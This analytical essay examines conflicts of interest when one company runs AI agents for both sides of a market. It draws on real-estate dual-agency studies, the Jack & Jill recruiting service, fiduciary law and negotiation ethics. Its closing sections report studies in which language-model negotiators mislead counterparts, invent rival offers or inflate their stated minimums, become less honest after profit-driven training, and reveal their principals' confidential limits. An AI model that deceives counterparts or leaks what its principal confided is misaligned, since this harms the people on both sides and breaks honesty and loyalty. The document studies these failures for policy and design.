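Here *V*(in) and *V*(out) are the values of the in-house and outside options to the buyer, *s* is the time and trouble saved by buying in-house, and *c* is the cost that the agent's steering adds to looking elsewhere.

In 64.3% of in-house sales, the in-house option was better for the buyer, while in the other 35.7%, a house listed by another brokerage would have suited the buyer better. Among the mismatched buyers who bought before a 2006 disclosure law, the median loss was $18,440 and the median cost of steering was $19,467. Looking elsewhere would therefore typically have cost these buyers slightly more than they would have gained from the better house.

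Steering made at most 35.7% of purchases worse, because some of those buyers may have knowingly accepted a slightly worse house for a quicker purchase. The same figure is a lower limit on the share of purchases that agents steered, because they may also have pushed other buyers towards houses that happened to suit them.

Buyers who were well matched in-house had a median gain of $25,501, and their total gains exceeded the others' total losses. Forbidding people to buy houses listed by their own agent's firm could therefore do more harm than good. Requiring them to use a separate agent for the purchase would still let them buy those houses.

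The weakest part of the method is how it infers buyers' tastes from their purchases. If an agent steers someone into a house with a big garden, the purchase counts as evidence that the buyer likes gardens. Han and Hong allow for such mistakes but assume these are unrelated to the features of the house.

### What the agents were paid

The link with pay is stronger evidence that agents steered on purpose. Nearly nine in ten agents surveyed by Zillow said independent representation was good for buyers, but fewer than two-thirds thought it helped agents (Real Estate News, *Divergent views on what benefits buyers, what's best for agents*, 2026).

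Some brokerages in Han and Hong's data took a share of every commission, while others charged their agents a fixed monthly fee. The brokerages that took a share had more reason to pay the in-house bonuses that Brobeck describes. Before the disclosure law, buyers' agents at these firms were 1.1 percentage points more likely to complete an in-house sale. The difference was 4.2 points when the commission offered to the buyer's agent was below the usual 2.5%, which made an in-house bonus more attractive by comparison.

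Listing brokers can make dual agency more likely by offering outside agents a smaller commission. In *Determinants of dual agency transactions*, Waller and Li (2026) found that offering the buyer's agent less than 2% was associated with a 57.6-percentage-point higher predicted probability of dual agency than offering more than 3%. Longer listing contracts, sparse information and "hip-pocket" listings, which brokers keep off the shared database, also made dual agency more likely.

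The size of the commission effect is doubtful. In the 2018 version's data, about 23% of listings offering under 2% ended in dual agency, compared with about 10% of those offering over 3%, a gap of only 13 points before adjusting for other differences. The 2018 version also reported an 84.4% increase by misreading a coefficient as a percentage. For a home with a 12% chance of dual agency, that coefficient would raise the chance to about 37%. The 2018 version found that more expensive homes were less likely to sell through dual agency, while the 2026 version found they were more likely to.

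Cause and effect may also be reversed, because a broker who already has a buyer in mind has little reason to take more photos or offer an outside agent a generous fee.

Giving each side its own broker doesn't remove the problem if the buyer's agent is still paid out of the seller's commission. Barry, Fried and Hatfield (2025), in *Et Tu, Agent?*, found that homes offering buyers' agents low commissions got fewer page views on Redfin's website, which suggests that agents were forwarding them to fewer clients. Nationwide, the homes with the lowest commissions took 33% longer to sell, and in a typical local market they had a 75% greater risk of not selling. These results suggest that agents' fiduciary duty was not enough to stop them from steering clients away from low-commission homes, although industry groups had argued that it would be.

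### What disclosure changed

The law in Han and Hong's study, which took effect in March 2006, required an agent serving both sides to explain the relationship to them in writing, as early as possible and before any offer. Afterwards, the link between agents' pay and in-house sales became much weaker. Differences in matching skill between brokerages with different pay arrangements can't easily explain this alone, because a disclosure form wouldn't change how skilled they were.

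The predicted share of in-house sales fell from 19.4% to 17.4%. Han and Hong estimate that the share would have been 18.8% without the law, and that buyers gained $690 million in total. The share of in-house buyers who got the better option rose from 62% to 68.1%, so almost a third still did not get it.

The results were similar in Hawaii, which made disclosure compulsory in 1984. Deng and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Gardiner and colleagues, which found that in-house sales lowered prices by 8.0% before the law and 1.4% after it. In-house sales also fell from 43.8% to 28.1% of the total, according to Li and Waller. Other changes in the housing market could explain part of this, but the evidence from both places suggests that disclosure reduces steering without ending it.

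### Would software steer in the same way?

The findings about fees are the most likely to apply to AI agents. Brokers had a reason to steer clients toward in-house sales, which paid more, and a company with agents on both sides can have the same reason. If its engineers adjust recommendations to increase revenue, the system may learn to put the matches that earn the company the most first, even if nobody intends it, and it would do so for every user at once. But an auditor could test software more easily than a broker, by giving it the same client twice and changing only the fee.

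Disclosure should also help, though perhaps less than it helped home buyers. A buyer who distrusts an agent's suggestions can browse other listings or drive around the neighbourhood. A job seeker whose agent has cut 2,000 vacancies to five can't easily tell what it left out, so disclosure would be more useful if the job seeker could also see the rejected jobs.

The losses on price may not carry over to AI agents, because they depend partly on brokers' limited time. An extra $10,000 on a house brings a broker with a 3% commission only $300, which may not be worth two more weeks of viewings. Software can make another enquiry for almost nothing. But a provider that earns money only when a match is made may still prefer a quick deal. Even without a commission, the shopping agents tested by Bansal and colleagues tended to take the first offer.

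Personal relationships also matter less for software. Kadiyali and colleagues learned from real-estate agents that brokerages often hold meetings to compare listings with buyers' requirements. They note that colleagues within one agency can trade favours more easily. A software agent has no colleague to repay, though it may share memory with the agent on the other side. The earlier version of that study found little difference between sales with one agent and sales with two agents from the same agency, so assigning each user a separate AI agent may not achieve much by itself.

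Relationships can also protect clients. A local broker who hopes for referrals has some reason to treat each seller well, while a company with millions of users loses little by disappointing one of them.

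## Can one company run the agents on both sides and stay loyal to each?

The recruiting start-up Jack & Jill runs an agent for each side, Jack for job seekers and Jill for employers, and promises that it can be loyal to both. In a text written for AI assistants to draw on when people ask about the company, last updated on 1 May 2026, it calls Jack "fiduciary to the candidate" and says the two agents "have no conflicts of interest". On Jack's own page, it tells candidates more simply, "He works for you."

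Tinker Tailor Talent Ltd. runs both agents, Jack and Jill. By May 2026, 179,000 professionals had spoken to Jack, and about 1,000 start-ups were hiring through Jill. A human broker in this position would need informed consent from both clients.

### Who pays, and for what

Jack & Jill's *Simple pricing* uses the slogan "We only win when you win." Candidates pay nothing. An employer that hires someone from Jack's network pays 10% of the first-year base salary. Jack & Jill says traditional agencies charge 20–30%.

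That holds if the candidate's best option is a job that Jill is filling. Otherwise, the fee can give the company a reason to act against the candidate's interests. In a sample negotiation on Jack's page, an employer offers $128,000, Jack advises the candidate to ask for $148,000, and the employer agrees. The table shows what Jack & Jill would earn from that candidate in different circumstances under the rules in its *FAQs*.

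| What the candidate does | Fee to Jack & Jill |
|---|---|
| Accepts $128,000 from an employer that Jill introduced | $12,800 |
| Bargains that employer up to $148,000 | $14,800 |
| Was already in talks with the employer before the introduction | $0 |
| Takes a job with an employer that doesn't use Jill | $0 |
| Takes the $128,000 job and leaves after ten weeks | $0, after a refund |

A higher salary benefits both the candidate and the company, whose fee rises with it, but the company has proportionally more to lose if bargaining fails. Suppose the employer offers $128,000, the company's fee is 10% of the salary, and the candidate's next best option is worth $100,000. If the candidate asks for $148,000, there is a 25% chance that the employer will withdraw and a 75% chance that it will agree. Accepting the first offer would leave the candidate $28,000 better off than the next best option.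 Asking for more gives a 75% chance of being $48,000 better off, worth $36,000 on average, so the candidate should ask. The company would earn $12,800 if the candidate accepted the first offer, but a 75% chance of $14,800 is worth only $11,100 on average, so it does better if the candidate doesn't ask.

Asking is worth the risk for this candidate if the chance of losing the job is below about 42%, but it is worth it for the company only if that chance is below about 14%. The company would risk less if it could fill the job with another of its candidates, but then it would also have little reason to care which of them got the job.

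The fee creates a smaller conflict with the employer, because Jill's maker earns more when Jill's client pays more.

The last row of the table shows a conflict that arises after a candidate is hired. Employers get a full refund if a new hire leaves within three months, and candidates can keep talking to Jack after they start work. A new hire could ask Jack in the tenth week whether to leave for a better job, and the company that runs Jack would lose $12,800 if they left.

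Direct applications can also create a conflict of loyalty. If a candidate contacts a start-up before Jill introduces them, the start-up pays no fee, which might make the candidate slightly easier to hire. An adviser loyal only to the candidate would at least mention this.

A fee that depends on which job someone takes is a conflict of interest, even if nobody acts on it. But none of this shows that Jack gives bad advice. In the sample negotiation it pushes for more money, and a company that wants candidates to come back has a reason to treat them well.

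### What passes between the two agents

When an employer wants to meet a candidate, Jill contacts that candidate's Jack. Jack describes the job to the candidate by email or WhatsApp. If the candidate is interested, Jill introduces the two people. Neither gets the other's contact details unless both agree, according to Jack & Jill's *Introductions*.

In the same guide, Jack & Jill tells employers that Jack approaches candidates "on your behalf", although it tells everyone else that Jack never works for hiring companies. The employer writes or approves the pitch, and Jack tailors it to what it knows about the candidate's goals and preferences. If a candidate tells Jack that they are worn out and want to be home by six, Jack could use this to find them a job with short hours, as they hoped. It could also use what they confided to sell them a job, by opening every pitch with a line about work-life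 balance.

Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) notes that few rules directly govern a chatbot that uses people's private disclosures to persuade them, which makes companies' promises unusually important.

Employers get clearer protection for what they confide. Jack & Jill's *Getting Started* advises them to be explicit about their pay range and how flexible it is. This goes into the Brief, a document that only the employer and Jill can see, while candidates see only the pitch (Jack & Jill, *The Hiring Brief*).

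Candidates have no equivalent of the Brief. Jack & Jill's *Who is Jill?* describes each Jack as "wholly focused" on one person, but also tells employers that Jill "draws on all of that context" when searching for people. Creandum, the venture firm that led the company's $20 million funding round, writes more specifically in *The AI super-recruiters* that Jill "scans thousands of conversations from Jack's network".

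Some of what candidates say could cost them money if an employer learned it. A sample screen on Jack's page shows a user whose target salary is $105,000 in a market where the median is $155,000. An employer who knew that target could offer $110,000 and expect the user to accept. Jack & Jill promises candidates that their data "stays private", but its guides for employers don't explain whether Jill can read a candidate's target, or what Jill may do with it.

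Employers do see some signs of how ready a candidate is to move. Jack & Jill's *Search & Candidate Discovery* describes a green label, "Actively Looking", for people who are job hunting or between roles, and an amber one for people who would move only for the right job. Candidates choose their own label, but the company changes it if their behaviour doesn't match. The label helps employers in a hurry and candidates who want to be found quickly, but it also gives employers a hint about who can't afford to turn down a low offer.

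British law sets a minimum standard that probably applies here, since the company is based in London and finds people work. Under *The Conduct of Employment Agencies and Employment Businesses Regulations 2003*, an agency may not disclose information about a work-seeker without consent, except for purposes such as finding that person work. That exception covers much of what Jack might pass to Jill. But the agency needs separate consent to tell a candidate's current employer anything, and it can't refuse to help someone who withholds that consent. Jill's clients are likely to include some candidates' current employers, since 1,000 start-ups recruit from the same network.

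If the company were a fiduciary for both sides, it would face the same contradiction as a human broker who represents both. Its duty to the candidate would require it to reveal that the employer's pay range is flexible, while its duty to the employer would require it to keep that confidential.

### When the best job is outside the network

Jack looks beyond the company's own clients. It searches 14 million jobs a day, far more than 1,000 start-ups could offer, and its page shows sample matches at large companies such as Stripe and Monzo. A candidate who comes for a job that Jill is filling can also ask to see alternatives.

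The company earns nothing from most of those jobs, though. Han and Hong found that human brokers with a similar incentive steered some home buyers towards their own firm's listings. Jack could have the same effect without hiding anything, by describing Jill's jobs more warmly, sending them first, or setting a slightly higher standard for outside jobs before mentioning them.

Jill has the same problem in reverse. Employers can also search public profiles from LinkedIn and elsewhere, and Jack & Jill charges no fee for hires made that way. The best and cheapest person for an employer may therefore be someone who has never spoken to Jack.

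A high share of in-network hires wouldn't prove that Jack steers candidates toward paying clients. An introduction to a hiring manager helps a candidate a lot, and may make a job in the network a better choice than a slightly nicer job outside it with 400 applicants. An auditor would have to check whether Jack ranks paying clients' jobs above others that are equally suitable and equally easy to get.

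### Indeed's opposite answer

Indeed also supplies agents to both sides, but it disclaims any duty of this kind. According to Indeed's *Terms of Service*, updated on 7 July 2026, the company "does not and will not serve as an agent" of any employer or job seeker. Indeed defines "Agentic AI" in the terms as an algorithm that performs tasks on a person's instructions, and warns users not to confuse it with "other types of 'agent'".

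Indeed also requires job seekers to agree not to use the site as a substitute for their own judgment. It discloses that what employers pay affects which job advertisements people see, and that it uses job seekers' searches and clicks to recommend those job seekers to employers.

This is more accurate than a claim to have no conflicts. But Indeed markets Career Scout as a personal career coach and invites job seekers to let it fill in their applications. Someone who has told a coach about their worries may not read terms that, as Indeed admits, contain "a great deal of information".

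A company could decline to take sides and still promise to be careful. A transaction broker in Florida, for example, gives up loyalty but still owes skill, care and limited confidentiality. Indeed gives up more than loyalty. It disclaims liability for anything people do or don't do because of information they receive on the site, and it requires most disputes with users in the United States to go to individual arbitration.

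### Who can owe the duty?

Jack can't be a fiduciary in the legal sense, because Jack isn't a person. According to a comment in the Restatement of Agency, a computer program can't be an agent or a principal, only an instrument of the people who use it. If Jack reveals a candidate's target salary, any claim the candidate has is against Tinker Tailor Talent Ltd.

The Restatement predates software that people can talk to and that a distant company runs and can change overnight. Both the candidate and the company that runs Jack "use" it in some sense. An email that Jack sends with the candidate's permission may bind the candidate much as if they had typed it, but that doesn't release the company from its promises to the candidate.

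A label doesn't determine whether a company is a fiduciary, because the Restatement's test depends on what the parties agreed to do, whatever the contract calls it. Jack & Jill doesn't become a fiduciary just by using the word, although a candidate could cite it as evidence of what the company agreed to do. Indeed's disclaimer is evidence that it made no such agreement, but a court could still look at what its software does.

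Recent American law has made it harder for companies to blame their software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday, which supplies applicant-screening software, could be sued as an agent of its customers, because those employers had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge let an age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a much larger group of applicants. The case concerns discrimination law and doesn't make Workday a fiduciary for anyone. AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, stops companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

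So one company owes whatever duties exist to both sides, as Coldwell Banker did in the *Horiike* case.

### Proposals for loyal AI

Several writers want companies to take on such duties deliberately. In 2020, Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner proposed "AI loyalty". They call a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose any that remain and put users' interests first. By that definition, Jack would score well for searching outside its own network and badly for calling itself free of conflicts.

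*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman (2023), turns the legal idea into a procedure. The designer works out the context in which the system will operate, identifies its principals, assesses their best interests, and then considers what loyalty and care require. For a matching service, identifying the principals is already difficult, because Jack and Jill could count as two systems with one principal each or as one system with two.

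Noam Kolt is more doubtful about the usual remedies. Employers and clients have traditionally kept human agents loyal by rewarding them well, watching them and suing them when they cheat. Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that these methods may fail with systems that act very quickly, on a huge scale and for reasons nobody can easily inspect. He calls for new technical and legal measures to make agents' activity visible and hold somebody liable for it. The Loyal Agents project, a collaboration between Consumer Reports and Stanford researchers, is looking for practical ways to make an agent serve the consumer who uses it.

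One objection is that a company already owes loyalty to its shareholders. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised this in 2019 against a proposal to treat social-media companies as fiduciaries for their users' data. They argued that a company that makes money by exploiting users can't also put those users first, and that a vague duty might mainly make its business look respectable. The usual reply is that shareholders are entitled only to lawful profits, so a legal duty to users would limit what shareholders can ask for, just as a law firm's duty to its clients limits what its owners can ask for.

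That reply works for a firm with one client in a dispute, but not for a firm with a client on each side, because the conflict remains even if the owners don't care about money. A charity that ran Jack and Jill would still have to decide whether Jack may use information that Jill holds.

A "best interests" duty may also give the company too much discretion. A candidate may want a risky start-up job that Jack's designers think is bad for them. A duty to follow the candidate's informed wishes would be less paternalistic, but it requires the agent to find out what those wishes are, and agents are not yet reliable at that.

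### A wall between two copies of one model

The most obvious remedy is to copy designated agency, in which one firm gives each client their own broker. Suppose that Jack, the candidate's agent, and Jill, the employer's agent, run on the same language model but have separate memories, and neither can read what the other's client has said. Each could then advise its own client to hold out for a better salary, as a designated broker can.

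Software could enforce an information barrier better than people do, because a database can record every attempt to read a file, whereas two brokers may chat over lunch without leaving a record. Jack & Jill already uses one such barrier. According to its *Working with Jill*, each vacancy has its own Jill, which has information only about the candidates for that vacancy. But this barrier separates one vacancy from another, and employers can ask Jill to move candidates across it.

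The comparison with designated agency fails in several ways. Human brokers each have a licence and a reputation to lose and can refuse an order to betray a client, whereas two copies of a model have no licence or reputation, and their provider can change both with one line of instructions. Colorado's rule that colleagues aren't presumed to share knowledge makes sense for two people, but applying it to two programs under one company's control would mean assuming that they keep information separate, which needs to be checked.

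Giving the agents separate memories also doesn't stop either one from using what the model learned in training. If the provider trained the model on thousands of conversations with candidates, Jill might be able to estimate the lowest pay that people in a given job will accept without opening anyone's file. If both agents are the same model, Jill can also predict Jack's advice by considering what it would tell a candidate with this CV and this offer, since its answer is likely to resemble Jack's.

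The biggest difficulty is that a matching service has to combine the two sides' information, so a complete wall would leave Jill with nobody to recommend. The provider could instead have a third program read both files and report only whether two parties are compatible, but even a yes or no can reveal a secret. Suppose the program considers each candidate's minimum salary, and one candidate's is between $90,000 and $130,000. An employer could change the top of its pay range, search again and see whether that candidate still appears. By halving the possible range each time, it could find the minimum to the nearest $1,000 in six searches. Jack & Jill lets employers change the Brief at any time, and Jill then searches again. If salary affects those results, the company would need to guard against this, perhaps by matching people on broad pay bands and limiting how often an employer can change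 its range.

A wall between the two sides should therefore control which information crosses rather than block all of it. Candidates could have their own version of the Brief, which Jill can't read, and a separate summary that they approve before any employer or employer's agent sees it.

### Changing who pays

A wall does nothing about steering, because Jack can favour the company's clients without knowing any of their secrets. That takes a different fee.

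A flat fee per hire wouldn't be enough, and it would be slightly worse for candidates who bargain. In the earlier example, the company would gain nothing from a higher salary but could still lose its whole fee if the employer withdrew.

Employers could pay a subscription instead, so that no single hire earned the company anything. Jack & Jill doesn't currently offer this. Indeed comes closer, because it shows Talent Scout's lists of prospective candidates only to employers with a subscription or a premium advertising product. A subscription removes the reason to push a candidate into a particular job before the end of the month. But the company still depends on employers to renew, and candidates can't threaten to cancel because they pay nothing.

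If candidates paid a monthly fee whether or not they found a job, Jack would have less reason to prefer one employer to another. But like a dating app, it might have a reason to keep them searching. The people who most need help are also often the least able to pay the fee.

The law can also make loyalty harder. Under New York City's *Employment Agency Terms Conditions*, an agency can't charge an applicant before referring them to a job they accept, and can't collect the fee until the employer has paid the applicant. The rule protects people from agencies that take a deposit and find them nothing. But it also means that any fee an agency charges applicants must depend on a hire, which creates the incentive a loyal agent should avoid. A service that only gave advice might fall outside the rule.

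### Bringing your own agent

A candidate could avoid the shared company by using a personal agent from somewhere else. The target salary of $105,000 would stay with that agent, which could question Jack's suggestions and search for jobs that Jack didn't mention. It would earn nothing from Jill's clients, provided its maker had no deal with them.

An outside agent is the closest equivalent to a brokerage that represents only buyers, and it has the same weakness. It has no list of start-ups waiting to hear from it. To reach Jill's clients, it may have to go through Jack and give Jack much of the information the candidate wanted to protect. Platforms can also refuse to admit outside agents.

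Employers can already use their own agents to some extent. Indeed's terms allow applications to go to an employer's own "Agentic AI" and let employers give outside providers access to their accounts. If job seekers had to rely on the platform's agent while employers could bring their own, only employers would have an independent adviser. A platform that wants to treat both sides equally should let both bring agents on the same terms, and should not rank candidates lower for declining to use its own.

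An outside agent isn't necessarily loyal either. A general assistant may earn commissions, and if its maker also supplies the employers' agents, one company is still acting for both sides.

### Letting outsiders check

Candidates can't see a memory wall or a ranking formula, so someone else has to verify most of these remedies. An auditor could check for steering by changing only the fee, and could test the wall by telling Jack about an unusually low target salary and seeing whether the employer's summaries, scores or offers change.

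Such checks have some precedent in Britain, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. According to the ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report*, some suppliers had used people's information to build databases for marketing vacancies, usually without recruiters or candidates knowing. Some had also tried to pass all responsibility for data protection to the recruiters, under contracts so vague that they seemed deliberately broad. Other suppliers gave each recruiter a separate model and avoided collecting unnecessary personal information.

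The audits covered data protection, so a supplier could have passed while still ranking its paying clients first. To test loyalty, auditors would also need access to fees and rankings, and they would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model or its instructions.

### Giving up the promise

A company that can't or won't make these changes could stop claiming to be loyal and act as a transaction broker, helping both sides while telling them plainly that it won't advocate for either. It might tell Jack: "Employers pay us if you take a job through Jill. We won't tell them your minimum salary or tell you their maximum. For advice on whether to accept an offer, ask someone we don't pay."

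Jack & Jill would have to change its product as well as its wording. Jack would have to stop coaching candidates to demand another $20,000 from Jill's clients, because a neutral helper doesn't bargain for one side. Candidates might well prefer to keep the coaching and accept the conflict. But they can choose sensibly only if the company tells them, before they first talk to Jack, about the fee, the refund and what Jill can read. If it tells them later, whatever they have already confided will be in its records.

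## What may an agent keep secret, and when is it lying?

Even an agent that works only for the candidate has to tell the employer something. In the earlier example, the candidate would accept $100,000 and the employer would pay up to $120,000. Suppose the candidate has no other offers, and the employer asks the agent what salary it would take to hire the candidate.

The table gives five kinds of answer. American lawyers have a written rule about what they may say for a client, so the last column shows whether a lawyer could usually give the same answer.

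| Kind of answer | Example | Could a lawyer say it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "I don't discuss my client's minimum." | Usually |
| Puffery | "You won't find anyone better." | Usually |
| Misleading truth | "Two of your competitors have interviewed them." (Both turned them down.) | Not always |
| False limit | "They won't accept less than $115,000." | Usually |
| False fact | "They have an offer of $115,000." | No |

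An agent that stays silent is concealing information, and the employer knows that they don't have it. Giving any of the last three answers is deception, because the agent is trying to make the employer believe something false. Puffery is harmless only if nobody takes it literally.

### The rule for lawyers

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which states adopt with variations, forbids a lawyer acting for a client from knowingly making false statements of law or material fact to other people. Lawyers generally don't have to volunteer facts to the other side, according to the comments in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*. But they must speak up if silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless their duty of confidentiality prevents it.

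Surprisingly, a lawyer can often misstate a client's minimum without breaking the rule. According to an official comment on the rule, negotiators by convention don't usually treat price estimates or a party's settlement intentions as statements of material fact. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* still raises the question of whether misstating the minimum is puffery or deceit. According to The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024), one ethics committee also didn't count statements about negotiating goals and willingness to compromise as statements of material fact, but it did not excuse a lawyer who gives a false cost for something that will really cost $20 per employee.

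The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* prohibits a "specific, verifiable false claim", such as a false cost figure or a claim to have evidence that doesn't exist. An invented job offer is clearly such a claim. True but misleading statements are harder to classify, but the comment published by Washington Courts treats some of them, and some omissions, as equivalent to false statements.

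Rule 4.1 doesn't bind recruiters or software, and parts of it would fit AI agents badly. A client's minimum is often a vague intention that shifts during negotiation, so it can be hard to call a statement about it false. But an AI agent's instructions may contain an exact minimum, such as $100,000. If an agent with that minimum writes "I'm not authorised to accept less than $115,000", anyone who can read its instructions can see that the statement is false.

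To break Arizona's version of the rule, a lawyer must also know that the statement is false. If a language model invents a rival offer by itself, the candidate and the provider may both be unaware of it. A similar rule for AI agents would need to hold somebody responsible for false statements that reasonable testing would have caught.

### Is bluffing fair when both sides expect it?

The usual defence of bluffing is that it deceives nobody who knows how negotiation works. Albert Carr made this argument in a 1968 article comparing business to poker. If employers assume that every stated minimum is inflated, an agent who says "they won't accept less than $115,000" is only telling them that the candidate would like about that much. Hope Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, accepts that the lawyers' rule "permits a degree of guile".

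But a bluff is useful only if the other side gives it some weight. If the employer ignored stated minimums completely, the agent would have no reason to state a false one.

The convention also hurts people who tell the truth. Suppose an employer assumes that all candidates inflate their minimum by 15%. A candidate who needs $115,000 and says so will sound like someone who would take $100,000. The employer may then offer $105,000 and lose the hire.

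Poker players also choose to play and know the rules. Someone renting their first flat may not have chosen to bargain and may not know the rules, and people haven't yet settled what to expect from an AI agent. Some may assume that software reports figures accurately.

An agent can bargain hard without bluffing. It can ask for $119,000, because a request isn't a statement about the lowest acceptable salary, and it can decline to discuss the minimum. It should decline every time, because if it stays silent only when the minimum is low, the employer will learn that silence means a low minimum.

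### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is stricter than Rule 4.1 by default. It tells models not to mislead users, developers or third parties, and makes no general exception for negotiating positions. It would normally prohibit both the false limit and the false offer.

However, only explicit instructions can override this default. "Get me the highest salary you can" doesn't permit the model to invent an offer, but "tell them I have an offer of $115,000" might. The *Model Spec* notes, though, that using a model's output to mislead others may break OpenAI's usage policies. It also doesn't count a made-up statistic in a satirical article as a lie, because the user doesn't expect the truth there. A defender of bluffing could try to extend that reasoning to salary negotiations.

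On secrecy, OpenAI tells models to treat a user's private information as confidential when nobody has said whether they may share it. If somebody has explicitly marked the information as confidential, the company ranks the possible responses from best to worst:

1. Give a good answer.
2. Refuse to answer.
3. Lie by omission.
4. Tell an outright lie.
5. Reveal the secret.

OpenAI expects the lower options to matter only when someone is trying to trick the model. Suppose the employer asks, "Is the minimum above $95,000? Above $105,000?" A model that answers some of these questions and refuses others may give the figure away. It can keep the secret without lying by refusing all of them, whatever the answers would be. But if refusing would itself reveal the secret, OpenAI puts keeping it ahead of honesty to the person asking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still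 describes the document as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

Anthropic took a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The document mainly explains the reasons behind its guidance and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*. Under it, Claude should be honest with practically everyone it deals with, which would include an employer whose interests it doesn't represent. Technically true statements that are meant to mislead count as deception. That seems to leave less room than OpenAI's rule for a principal who wants the agent to bluff, while still letting the agent keep a secret.

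### Why secrecy costs people deals

Two people who hide their limits can miss a deal that would suit them both, even if neither lies. Economists have calculated the loss from such missed deals in a simple case.

Suppose the candidate's minimum is equally likely to be any figure from $100,000 to $140,000, and the same is true of the employer's maximum. Each knows only their own figure. They both submit sealed numbers. If the employer's number is at least as high as the candidate's, they agree on the midpoint. Otherwise, there is no deal.

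If both submitted their true limits, they would make every worthwhile deal. But a candidate who asks for an extra dollar gets an extra 50 cents if the deal goes through, so exaggerating a little is worth some risk of losing the job. The employer has the same reason to offer too little.

To find how far each should go, let *c* be the candidate's minimum and *v* the employer's maximum, both rescaled so that $100,000 is 0 and $140,000 is 1. In the best equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, they submit:

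- candidate's ask = (2/3)*c* + 1/4
- employer's bid = (2/3)*v* + 1/12

The bid reaches the ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, or $10,000. If the candidate's minimum is $100,000 and the employer's maximum is $120,000, the candidate asks for $110,000, the employer bids about $116,700, and they settle on roughly $113,300. If the candidate's minimum is $112,000 instead, the ask rises to $118,000 and the deal fails, even though both would have accepted $116,000.

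To work out the total loss, let *d* be the gap *v* − *c*. Positive gaps have a density of 1 − *d*, because large gaps are rarer than small ones. The possible gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The gain from the deals that go through is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. The two sides therefore get 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain even though they miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, because the deals they miss are the least valuable ones.

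Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure does better in this case if both sides can walk away and no outsider adds money. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) summarises their more general theorem, which rules out any procedure that guarantees every worthwhile trade while giving both sides a reason to be honest.

People can misstate their limits to a shared agent as easily as to each other, even if they both trust it. If the agent hears both limits in confidence and proposes the midpoint whenever a deal is possible, the candidate still gains 50 cents for each dollar of exaggeration. To make honesty worthwhile, the agent would have to turn away some pairs who could have agreed. In this example, the best it can do is turn away every pair whose limits are less than $10,000 apart and never change its mind, which would be hard for an agent paid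 for each hire.

The problem disappears if everyone knows in advance that some price would suit both sides. If no candidate needed more than $110,000 and every employer would pay at least that, a fixed salary of $110,000 would always work. The problem might also disappear if an agent had watched its principal closely enough to know their limit without asking. The principal couldn't fool that agent, but they would have given up the secret they most wanted to control.

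### Do language models lie when they bargain?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain with copies of themselves over groceries such as rice and soap. The buyer's and seller's agents each sent a price and a message per round, for up to six rounds. The researchers told both agents, one of them or neither the other's price limit, and ran each arrangement 80 times per model. GPT-5.2 then scored the agents' honesty about their own limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest).

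When only one agent knew both limits, its average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one exchange, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could go down to $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price for rice. Outright lies were rarer, but a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed its minimum price was about $1 higher than it really was. Opus 4.7 had the lowest average honesty score of the five models, so a developer's written standard doesn't determine how its models will bargain.

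The exact scores depend on the judge. A second model, GLM 5.2, classified more of the statements as outright lies, and a human checked only 20 trials. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use "lying" as a metaphor, without claiming that the models have intentions, but a buyer who pays too much is harmed about as much either way.

The misleading messages didn't help much. The agent that didn't know the other's limit got between 58% and 70% of the gain, the reverse of what standard theory predicts. Uninformed agents opened with ambitious offers, often beyond the other's limit, while informed agents asked for less and conceded more. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, but this doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's.

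The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible. Nothing in the training rewarded deception, yet honesty fell by 0.35 points for a trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for a trained seller. One training method made the seller so aggressive that the average price exceeded the most the untrained buyer's principal was willing to pay. When the researchers trained the model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals and wasted up to 14% more of the possible gain. A provider that trains its agents only on the salaries they win may therefore unintentionally make them dishonest.

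*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models made up alternative offers to strengthen their position, GPT-o4-mini most often. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), the deception rate was above 84% even when the instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive increased the density of deception in GPT-5's bids but didn't help it win. In longer contests, some strong models won 66% of the time with permission, compared with 80% without it.

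### Do they keep their principals' secrets?

An agent that misleads the counterpart may still betray its principal. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as negotiators for a simulated person. The 1,435 scenarios included dealings with recruiters, landlords and roommates. Each agent was given its principal's limit and some private facts, and could ask the principal for permission before agreeing to anything.

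The counterpart followed a fixed script. If the agent revealed its principal's limit, the counterpart offered exactly that and refused to improve on it. Liu could therefore measure how much the principal lost when the agent carelessly revealed the limit in a single sentence.

Agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. They usually still respected the limit after revealing it, and in 16 of the 17 models they revealed it more often than they broke it. One agent was negotiating a refund from an internet company that had offered $140. It asked for $165, but threatened a complaint if the parties couldn't agree "at or above $145". The company paid $145.

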